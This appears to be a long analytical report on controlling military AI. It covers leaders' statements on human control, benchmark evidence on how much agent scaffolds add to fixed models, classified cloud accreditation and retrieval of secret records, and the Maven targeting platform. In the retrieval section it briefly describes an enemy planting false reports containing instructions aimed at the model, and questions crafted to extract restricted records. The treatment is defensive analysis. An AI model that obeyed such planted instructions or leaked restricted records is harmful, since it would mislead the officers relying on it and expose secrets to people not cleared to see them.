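The most recent statements followed a meeting between President Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the American account, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on television the next day. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. But he also described the agreement as a ban on launching a "major military operation" without human involvement. At the headquarters, the first version would require an officer to take part in every decision about a strike, while the second might allow the assistant to send one aircraft to bomb one bridge without an officer.

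The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the countries should communicate and coordinate to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His statement covers civilian as well as military AI, but Xinhua presents it only as something he called for. It doesn't describe an agreement on this or mention military decisions. Neither AsiaOne nor Xinhua quotes a written text of the agreement that Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

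At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). That is consistent with what Bessent described, since a promise about military decisions places no requirements on the companies that build the models. The lack of requirements on companies probably makes conduct rules more attractive to a government that opposes most other kinds of AI regulation.

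### Checking a promise

A rule on conduct is hard to check until someone has broken it, and by then the harm may be done. An officer who spends an hour on a plan and one who approves it after five seconds look much the same from outside the headquarters. A state could also keep the rule in peacetime and change the permissions on the first day of a war. The law of war has the same limitation, since a court can usually establish who was responsible for a strike only afterwards. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme anyway.

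Human control could also fade without anyone deciding to break the rule. Fujimoto and Benz describe commanders who compare people with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems and keep handing over more of the work, until operations become too complex for a human to oversee meaningfully. Petrov's decision was useful because he could doubt the machine and act on that doubt. After such a handover, an officer would still be at headquarters but might have no practical basis for rejecting a plan.

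Supporters of conduct rules can reply that some promises hold without inspectors because both sides want to keep them. A leader seems to gain little from a machine that can start a nuclear war without human approval. Such a promise also has a diplomatic setting. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced agreements on nuclear risks in China on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

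States can also prepare for the promise to fail. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). China's foreign ministry said they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Fujimoto and Benz cite a warning that if one country's AI causes an accident and another country mistakes it for an attack, calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult, partly because nobody may be able to explain what the system did. A channel would at least let the first country say it was an accident, though the second might not believe it.

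This reply is fairly strong for nuclear launch, where a mistake could destroy both sides. It is much weaker for ordinary strike planning, because an air force that cuts human review gets faster and may suffer no consequences. State-backed hacking is an even harder case for it, since governments usually deny doing it.

### The disputed questions of fact

An agreement could combine these approaches, as Fujimoto and Benz's proposals already do. How much to rely on each depends partly on politics and partly on five questions that evidence can help answer.

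1. How much does the scaffold add to a fixed model? If the gain is small or predictable, negotiators can set a cap on models and know roughly what they are limiting. A large gain that arrives after the treaty is signed would favour covering the system.

2. Do military users have to change the weights? Where they do, a fingerprint check could reveal the altered copy, though not its purpose. The invented headquarters assumes that they don't.

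3. Can a military replace one model with another? If it takes a few days and costs little in performance, restricting a particular model or company achieves little, and the scaffold is the more durable part of the system. If replacement is slow and painful, the few companies with the best models have real leverage.

4. Who can observe how a model is used? A conduct rule is easier to enforce when a provider can see the prompts. On an air-gapped network, the only witnesses may work for the military that made the promise.

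5. Can an agreement define a deployed system precisely enough to count it, and can inspectors examine it without learning military secrets? If not, system rules could fail even if their supporters are right about where the danger lies, leaving states with caps on models and promises about conduct.

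## How much does a scaffold add when the model stays the same?

Researchers can measure how much a scaffold improves a model's performance by running the same model in several scaffolds on the same tasks and comparing the scores. Almost all such comparisons have used civilian tasks, mostly programming.

### Measuring the gain in training compute

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed expressing such improvements as an amount of training. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$ on some test, and scores $p^*$ after someone adds a scaffold or another enhancement. Let $C'$ be the compute a developer would need to train a model that scores $p^*$ without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is then

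$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

LATS is a scaffold that makes a model try several approaches to a problem, reflect on the failures and search for the most promising path. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4, which was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. Common estimates put the training compute of the two models at about $2 \times 10^{24}$ and $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so LATS helped at least as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. It changed no weights, but it could take up to eight steps, with five candidates per step and two model calls per candidate. It could therefore use up to $8 \times 5 \times 2 = 80$ times as much computing per problem as a single call.

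The gain from a scaffold varies too much between tasks for negotiators to allow for it with a single correction, such as a training limit ten times lower to offset a gain of 10. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar "safety buffer" for dangerous abilities. Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 at arithmetic and factual questions, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. But Toolformer gained almost nothing at translation from its translation tool.

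The survey found that most enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, but that result isn't about scaffolds alone, because developers fine-tuned some of the systems, including Toolformer, to use tools. The survey also relies on other researchers' published results, and Davidson and colleagues warn that those researchers may have chosen benchmarks that made their methods look good.

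The measure doesn't work when a bare model can't do the task. One team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it synthesise chemicals. No amount of extra training would let a model do that without the equipment.

### One model in several scaffolds

More recent experiments hold the weights fixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. The questions involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace published predictions before collecting the data. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a basic agent loop. The second has the same model act as a planner, an actor and a rater who checks progress, and the third makes the model write a complete plan before it starts work. Each model was to try every question three times in each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255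 planned runs finished.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, answering 56% of the harder questions correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point difference excludes runs affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's service, and falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as wrong answers. GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, varied by only 6 points on the same questions.

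The scaffolds also had different tools, which may explain much of the 28-point gap. ReAct had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did about equally well in the two scaffolds that had the same tools. Starace also left extended reasoning off to save money. With it on, Opus might have done some of the planner's work unprompted.

Zhang and colleagues, who argue that scaffolds often matter at least as much as models on long tasks, ran a smaller comparison. They tested each of three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with automatic tests for the repairs. The minimal scaffold had no way to recover from errors. The improved one compressed the conversation and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. The scores are percentages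 of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold | Range across scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
| Range across models | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | |

The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models. The design made a result like this likely, because Zhang and colleagues chose models of similar ability and deliberately chose very different scaffolds. They don't claim that the ratio is universal, but the grid does show that an ordinary set of software improvements can add 8 to 13 points to a good model's score.

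Published results include many gains of similar size. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in an open-source scaffold and between 72% and 75% in one built by its developer, xAI. An automated process that rewrote GPT-5.4's scaffold raised its score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. Simplifying a scaffold can also help. When the company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Some of these figures come from companies describing their own products, and other settings may have changed along with the scaffold.

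### Changing the model instead

The June 2026 survey by Guo and colleagues has figures for the opposite comparison, in which the scaffold stays the same and the model is replaced with a newer one. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks.

| Test | Scaffold | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% | Claude Opus 4, 73.2% | 24.2 |
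| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 52.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8% | 24.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Codex CLI | GPT-5, 49.6% | GPT-5.5, 82.2% | 32.6 |

For comparison, among the 20 models with Terminal-Bench 2.0 results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. On these figures, moving up a few model generations raises scores roughly twice as much as switching from a poor scaffold to a good one. Guo and colleagues caution that the data come from public leaderboards, where teams used different prompts, budgets and reasoning settings.

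Scaffolds add much more in web browsing. On WebArena, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on realistic websites, GPT-4o scored 13.1% with almost no scaffold and 54.6% with the best one. Much of this gain is due to the low starting score. A model with no good way to read a page or click a button fails at nearly everything, so the first competent scaffold raises the score a lot. Replacing one competent scaffold with another usually adds much less.

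Several studies of finished products suggest that swapping one scaffold for another usually makes little difference. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three popular coding scaffolds, then repeated the runs with nothing changed. Swapping the scaffold altered about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. Where they could put a limit on the difference between two scaffolds, it was 2 to 5 points, although one scaffold trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do, compared Claude Code and Codex with its own default scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). When METR resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead about half the time (50.7%), and Codex only 14.5% of the time.

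*BC-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, found significant differences between models but not between two scaffolds, though it made only four comparisons. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the same model's pass rates differed by no more than 8 points across scaffolds, but its token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. For a military with few chips, the difference in token use could matter more than the difference in pass rates.

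The choice of scaffold matters more for smaller models. *Pairing Matters* (2026) reports gaps of 28 to 44 points across six scaffolds for each of three lightweight models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), with 350 tasks and three runs of each, found a gap of up to 24.3 points across seven scaffolds. These results suggest that strong models need less help from a scaffold. If so, that would help negotiators, because as models improved, the bare model's score would become a better guide to what anyone could build with it.

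### Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open-weight models, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek, in both a simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and a complex one, OpenCode. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, the complex scaffold's advantage fell from 6.00 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 for the strongest. The advantage didn't shrink steadily across the DeepSeek models. The weakest gained little, perhaps because it couldn't use the extra features, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest scored 34.3% in one scaffold and 33.7% in the other.

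For a weaker model $M_1$, a stronger model $M_2$, a simple scaffold $H_1$ and a complex one $H_2$, the change in the gain is

$$D = [B(M_2,H_2) - B(M_2,H_1)] - [B(M_1,H_2) - B(M_1,H_1)],$$

where $B$ is the benchmark score. A negative $D$ means that the stronger model gained less. For the Qwen models, $D = 2.67 - 6.00 = -3.33$ points. Starace had predicted a negative value too, but on the harder GAIA questions, replacing ReAct with the planner, actor and rater added 19.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and 27.9 for Opus, so $D = +8.6$.

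Task difficulty seems to explain much of this conflict. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. Hu and colleagues found the reverse of their bug-fixing result on harder, more open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models consistently did better with the complex scaffold. So a scaffold may add less on any given task as models master it, but still help on harder tasks that weaker models couldn't attempt. If so, negotiators can't count on better models making scaffolds unimportant.

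Gains can also appear to shrink because scores close to 100% leave little room for improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answered all of Starace's harder document questions in the simplest scaffold, so planning could not have helped them. But this limit doesn't explain all of the shrinkage. On a public leaderboard that Hu and colleagues examined, OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with its successor. As a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent had failed, the advantage still fell from 29% to 16%. DeepSeek's strongest model also gained almost nothing from OpenCode, even though two-thirds of the tasks were unsolved.

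Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models specifically to fix bugs. If so, the weights now contain skills that a scaffold once had to supply, and an inspector testing the model alone would be more likely to find them.

### Poor matches and tight budgets

Some large gaps reflect a bad pairing of model and scaffold more than the value of scaffolds in general. Haiku answered 22.6% of the easier GAIA questions in the scaffold that plans first, about 23 points below its best result. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found that improvements tuned for one model carry over only partly to others. A study will therefore find a large effect if it tries a scaffold with the wrong model, and may find hardly any if it uses well-matched products. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 pairings and reports that the best scaffold for a model changes with the task, but it can't isolate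 the cause because it used one run per task and unequal budgets.

A scaffold feature that helps when a model has few tokens available can hurt when it has many. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context, which a coding agent fills quickly. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and intervened when the model got stuck raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Hu and colleagues gave their models far more context, and compressing the conversation lowered scores on the program-writing test by 4 to 5 points, apparently because it discarded details the model needed later.

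### Better odds or new abilities

A higher average score can mean that a system now solves problems it never could before, or that it more often solves those it used to solve occasionally. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated the two by letting systems try each task many times. They measured pass@1, the average success rate of a single try, and pass@$k$, the share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ tries. If a model has probability $q$ of solving a task and its tries are independent, then

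$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

A scaffold that raises $q$ from 10% to 50% adds 40 points to pass@1. At 64 tries it adds almost nothing, because the original system would already succeed at least once 99.9% of the time.

On a test of predicting criminal charges from the facts of a case, an automatically tuned scaffold lifted a 20-billion-weight model 16 points above a 120-billion-weight model in a basic scaffold. With 64 tries each, the larger model led 60% to 56%. Most of the gains followed this pattern. Kim and colleagues also tested question answering and tasks in simulated phone-style apps, comparing the tuned systems with a larger model or with the same model reasoning for longer. On the hardest tasks, no tuned system beat the stronger alternative at any number of tries. This is good evidence for supporters of a cap, since it suggests that better software can't easily make up for a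 weaker model on the problems they care about most.

But one of their examples points the other way. Asked who produced the film *Blow Out*, a small model in its original scaffold failed in all 128 tries because its second search repeated the question and never found the page on George Litto. The tuned scaffold searched for the name found in the first search. It reached the right page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times, although the model reasoned no better than before.

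### What carries over to military planning

The headquarters' target files resemble the page on Litto, except that they are secret. A stronger model might guess a film producer from its training data, but no model can know how many missiles are at an airfield this evening unless someone tells it. None of these benchmarks measures the value of secret data or of a connection to weapons, and for an assistant whose main job is to combine current records, that may well be the largest part of what the scaffold adds. The benchmark figures probably understate the scaffold's contribution to such work. (Military question-answering tests mostly bear on a different issue, whether users need to change the weights.)

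These figures may overstate how much a scaffold helps with planning. Many coding scaffolds get their gains by running tests and having the model fix whatever failed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement between their last two scaffolds to checking and recovery. Ordinary software can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a bridge, but not whether destroying the bridge is a good idea. The gain also depends on how many tries the user gets. For an officer who needs one sound plan, the relevant measure is pass@1, which scaffolds often improve. A hacker who can try repeatedly and see immediately what worked is closer to pass@64, where Kim and colleagues found smaller gains.

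Evidence from outside programming is limited, but *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed rules for dealing with bank customers, using 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold. One model followed the rules in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its answers, and in 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. Another showed no significant difference between scaffolds. A military that stores its rules on civilian harm in a searchable database, instead of putting them in every prompt, could see a similar drop with some models but not others.

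Limited hardware may also make the scaffold more important. An air-gapped headquarters with only a few chips might have to run a small model with a short context, and the largest differences between coding scaffolds have appeared under those conditions.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with the tasks, budgets and scoring held constant. For military planning, the experiment would also have to vary access to data. Researchers could invent a country with airfields, munitions records and air defences, so that nobody needed a security clearance and no model could have seen the answers in training. They could then run three generations of one model family in a basic agent loop, a good commercial scaffold and a scaffold tuned for each model, both with and without access to the invented country's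 data. Running each of these 18 combinations five times on 200 planning tasks would take 18,000 runs, fewer than the 22,050 in *Claw-SWE-Bench*.

Experienced planners would grade the results without knowing which system produced them, since automatic tests would miss much of what makes a plan good. Every system would get the same number of tokens, and the repeated runs would show how much of any difference was due to chance. The most informative comparison would be between the oldest model in its tuned scaffold and the newest model, with both using the database. If the old model's plans were nearly as good, a cap on new models would do little to limit military planning. If its plans were clearly worse on the hard tasks, even when the planners picked the best of its five attempts, a cap could limit such planning without anyone inspecting the scaffold.

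## How classified clouds and retrieval supply military knowledge

Real target files are secret and have to stay on the military's own networks, unlike an invented country's airfield records, which researchers could load onto any computer. The provider therefore has to install the model on those networks. The security checks for this mostly cover buildings, computers and staff. Ordinary search software can then put secret records into the model's prompts.

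### What accreditation examines

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), part of the Pentagon, decides which commercial clouds may hold military data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out two steps. DISA first assesses a particular cloud service, not the whole company, and grants it a provisional authorisation if it is secure enough. An official responsible for the military system that will use the service then decides whether to accept the risk to that system's data.

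For Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, the provider must use dedicated machines in a building approved for classified work. The machines must form a closed environment, physically separate from those serving customers outside the federal government. Software barriers are enough to separate one federal customer from another. The military must be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that only it controls. The provider has no rights to the data and can use it only as the contract allows. It must also give 30 days' notice of significant changes, disclose its subcontractors' cloud services and list every place where it might store the data, and a record of this information would be very useful to an arms inspector.

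Few companies can meet these conditions. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a secret cloud with three regions more than 500 miles apart, a direct connection to the Pentagon's secret network, and operators who are cleared US citizens. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a Secret Region authorised at the same level.

DISA expects a provider's secret cloud to be an "exact or close copy" of its commercial one. This applies to the infrastructure, not to any model running on it, and DISA leaves normal software approval to other processes. But protecting data in a secret cloud doesn't require the provider to change a model's weights.

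DISA's guide covers information classified up to secret. Missions above that level follow other policies, and the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes Impact Level 7 as covering top secret and other highly sensitive information. An outsider can compare a claim of Level 6 authorisation with DISA's published rules, but the guide contains no such rules for Level 7.

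### From one supplier to eight agreements

In November 2024, Anthropic and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI platform. An Amazon service connected the models to the platform, and both ran in Palantir's classified Level 6 environment on Amazon's cloud. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) lists the intended uses, including finding patterns in large amounts of data and reviewing documents.

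Palantir's technology chief promoted the partnership by citing an American insurer that had used 78 agents, built on the same platform and Claude, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. One company's platform and one family of models thus served both insurance underwriters and intelligence analysts, which is close to a real version of the hospital and the headquarters. The announcement doesn't establish that the two groups used models with identical weights.

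In summer 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December, it opened GenAI.mil at Level 5, the highest level for unclassified data. DefenseScoop reported that Anthropic was then the only original partner on the portal whose models were also part of classified work. The Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic over contract terms. On May 1, 2026, it announced the agreements covering Levels 6 and 7 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

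Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the group as a mix of open-source developers, proprietary developers and infrastructure companies. A cloud company can host other companies' models, so the list doesn't show which models will run on which network.

It is also unclear how much changed that day. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes all eight companies' AI as approved for both levels, but reports that some companies were still finalising contracts and that the Pentagon gave no dates. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorisation. Some classified users did have the newer models by September, as shown by what Michael told Vincent and other reporters about how users of Maven, a military platform that Palantir supplies, compared ChatGPT with Grok.

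Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, saying that the department was going to widen access by putting frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which have extra restrictions. A provider could then install the same model file on several networks. The information a user could get from each copy about enemy air defences would depend mostly on the databases connected to it.

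### Searching secret records

Indexing software splits each document into passages before anyone asks a question. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) converted 8,119 public US military documents into structured text, divided them at section boundaries and removed near-duplicates. They used retrieval to write training examples for a specialised military model, but the same search steps work with an unmodified model.

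A separate embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The index stores each vector with its passage. For secret records, it must also store the source, date, classification label and a list of who may read the passage.

When an officer asks a question, the system should first exclude every record that the officer may not read. If $A(u)$ is the set of records open to user $u$, and $s(q,d)$ measures how well record $d$ matches question $q$, the search returns

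$$R(q,u) = \text{the } k \text{ records in } A(u) \text{ with the highest } s(q,d).$$

Retrieval software should filter records by the user's clearance before passing them to the model, because a cleverly worded question might get the model to reveal records it was told to keep confidential. Training a model on the secret files would create a similar problem, because the weights can't restrict each file to the users cleared to read it. Two officers with different clearances can share an unmodified model if the search gives each of them only the records they are cleared to see.

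Park and colleagues scored passages in two ways. In keyword search, passages score higher when they share words with the question, especially rare ones, which helps with exact names such as a squadron's number. Embedding search compares the vectors and can match "runway closed" to a question about whether aircraft can take off. They then reranked the passages from both searches with another embedding model.

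The scaffold puts the best passages into the prompt, each with a record number, and tells the model to answer from them and cite the numbers. Adding records changes what the search returns, but not the model's weights. The officer can open a cited record to check the answer. This is worth doing because the model also generates the citations, and it may cite a record that doesn't support the claim.

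### Six aircraft or three

Suppose that at 20:30 on Wednesday, an officer at the invented headquarters asks how many aircraft can take off from Varrow, an invented airfield, at 04:00 on Thursday. Nothing in the model's training data mentions Varrow, so without retrieval the model can only decline to answer or make up a number. With retrieval, a search finds three records.

| Record | Filed on Wednesday | Contents |
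|---|---|---|
| M-1, maintenance log | 18:00 | 10 aircraft at Varrow, 3 under repair |
| F-2, fuel report | 19:00 | 42,000 litres available, 7,000 needed per aircraft |
| N-3, runway notice | 20:00 | Runway open from 03:00 |

The runway will be open, so the limit is either aircraft or fuel:

$$\min\left(10-3,\ \frac{42{,}000}{7{,}000}\right) = \min(7,6) = 6.$$

The assistant answers six and cites all three records, which is correct.

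At 21:20, another unit takes half the fuel. A clerk files a new report showing 21,000 litres, enough for three aircraft, but the index updates only on the hour. When the officer asks again at 21:40, the assistant still answers six, with the same citations. The model has done the arithmetic correctly on an old number. After the 22:00 update, it answers three. If the assistant displays the time of each record, an officer who notices that the fuel report is from 19:00 can phone the airfield.

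An inspector who copied the model file and ran it elsewhere would learn nothing about Varrow, because the facts are in the database, the index and perhaps the saved conversations. Keeping the answer current by retraining would mean changing the weights every hour and finding a way to stop the model from giving the old figure.

### Missed records and overlooked facts

Public tests of retrieval on military text use public documents. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 500 questions from US Army manuals, each answerable from a single passage. One asks what a reconnaissance team must do if it meets the enemy, and the answer is to return to its release point. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions using retrieved passages, and GPT-5 then classified the faults in its answers.

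| Fault | Share of the 500 questions |
|---|---|
| More detail than the reference answer | 58.4% |
| Failed to extract the answer from the retrieved text | 11.0% |
| Too little detail | 9.8% |
| Conflicted with the retrieved text | 6.6% |
| Search ranked the right passage too low | 5.0% |
| Invented a fact | 2.6% |

An answer could have several faults, and only 31.1% had none. This figure overstates the problem. Each reference answer was short because it came from one passage, so an answer that added something from another passage could count as too detailed, though a user might not mind. Gao and colleagues checked GPT-5's classifications by hand on 30 questions, ten of them from the Army set, and found no errors.

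GPT-4o-mini failed to extract an answer about twice as often as the search missed the passage. It is now an old, small model, and a better one would probably overlook less, but it still couldn't use a passage that the search hadn't returned.

Questions that need several records are riskier. If a search has an independent 5% chance of missing each record, it has a $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$ chance of missing at least one of three. In the Varrow example, missing the fuel report would change the answer from six to seven, and the other two records would not reveal the mistake.

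Returning more passages reduces the chance of missing a relevant one but gives the model more irrelevant text. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of passages from one to ten with a small open-weight model, correctness typically peaked at three to five. No embedding model they tested was best across the Army manuals, cybersecurity documents and bridge-engineering documents. A military would have to tune the search on its own files, which outsiders can't see.

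Army manuals are also easier to search than intelligence reports because they change slowly and rarely contradict each other. Every question in the test had an answer in the collection, and the test included no outdated reports or records planted by an enemy.

Planted records could be the harder problem, because search software scores relevance but doesn't directly measure truth. An enemy who expects the headquarters to record its radio traffic could broadcast a false report about the air defences at the bridge. The report would rank highly because it is about the right bridge. It could also contain instructions written for the model, which would appear in the same prompt as the officer's question. An air gap doesn't prevent this, since the military brings the intercepted text onto the network.

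### Wrong labels and combined secrets

Access rules work only if the classification labels are right. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an October memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap "vital data in stovepipes". An earlier public notice about the system the Pentagon plans to use reported high error rates and frequent over-classification. If someone labels the Varrow fuel report too high, it drops out of the officer's search without warning, and if someone labels a sensitive report too low, the assistant may quote it to people who should never see it.

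The Pentagon's pilot will use AI tools to help assign the labels. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce labelling mistakes but could also produce them faster.

Wallin also warned that an adversary can infer a secret from several pieces of declassified information. Retrieval can expose secrets the same way inside a classified network because it is designed to combine records. The maintenance log, fuel report and runway notice may each be fairly routine, but together they show that Varrow can send up only three aircraft on Thursday morning. A filter that checks each record separately would let all three through, so the system would also have to check the finished answer. Judging how sensitive an answer is can be much harder than reading a label.

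### What GenAI.mil lacks

The use of GenAI.mil, a fairly basic portal, suggests that capable commercial models are useful even without most of these connections. Mazol said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, with "homebrew, bespoke models" from places such as the Air Force Research Laboratory. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day.

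OpenAI's version offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are saved set-ups for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. Pentagon officials said more features would follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In June, OpenAI had expected to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The launch came on August 31, so even for unclassified work, the military had to wait for a product that civilians already used.

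A user who can upload files but can't connect an inbox has to find the right messages and add them to the conversation by hand. This may partly explain why the official who pays for Claude at home gets so much less done on government systems. Another official told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, so plain chat is still useful for some work.

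The agent counts don't establish how well connected the portal is. Harper cites an official's count of 100,000 from earlier in 2026, lower than the War Department's figure, and neither count separates agents that fill in travel forms from those that search live logistics records.

Better connections would also need more computing power. In their main tests, Gao and colleagues gave the model ten passages of up to 800 tokens each, which can turn a one-line question into a prompt of 8,000 tokens. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department lacked the capacity to put AI into everything and wanted models of the right size for each job. Smaller models may do about as well at looking up facts, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models didn't consistently give better answers from the same passages.

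## How targeting and planning platforms use language models

GenAI.mil's users still have to give the model much of their information by hand, whereas the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, already has the connections to supply it. Maven grew out of a project that the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). A month later, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

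### One target, from detection to strike

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a road. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven would handle it. The paper draws on public demonstrations, news reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

An image recogniser running on the live video draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. The platform puts the detection on a map, along with radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

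An officer then selects the launcher and looks for something to hit it with. A ranking algorithm compares the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. A simple version might give each aircraft a penalty

$$s = t + \lambda f,$$

where $t$ is the minutes to strike, $f$ is the tonnes of fuel, and $\lambda$ is how many minutes of delay planners would accept to save a tonne. If one jet needs 12 minutes and 4 tonnes, and another needs 20 minutes and 1.5 tonnes, the first wins by 20 to 23 when $\lambda = 2$. When $\lambda = 4$, the second wins by 26 to 28. The officer picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through drone or satellite feeds.

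None of these steps needs a language model. In Maven, the language model mostly helps people decide what to do with the detections. Palantir's AI platform connects the model to Maven through several tools. One answers questions about documents that users upload, another offers assistants that have their own data and tools, and a third lets users build small programs without writing code. An analyst could ask what else intelligence reports have mentioned near the road, or request several possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. A model might find, for example, that the launcher returns to the same shed every evening.

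Accounts differ on how close the language model comes to choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven with Anthropic's Claude to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists after a strike. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Manson says that the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but don't find the targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Claude scans and summarises documents. All three could be right if a recognition system finds the targets and the language model only sorts the list. Sorting would still strongly affect which targets officers consider when they have time only for the top of the list.

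### Which parts an inspector could recognise

| Component | Job in the example | What an inspector would find |
|---|---|---|
| Image recogniser | Labels the launcher | Weights trained on military images |
| Database and map | Combine the detection with other records | Secret records, but no weights |
| Language model | Summarises reports and drafts options | General-purpose weights |
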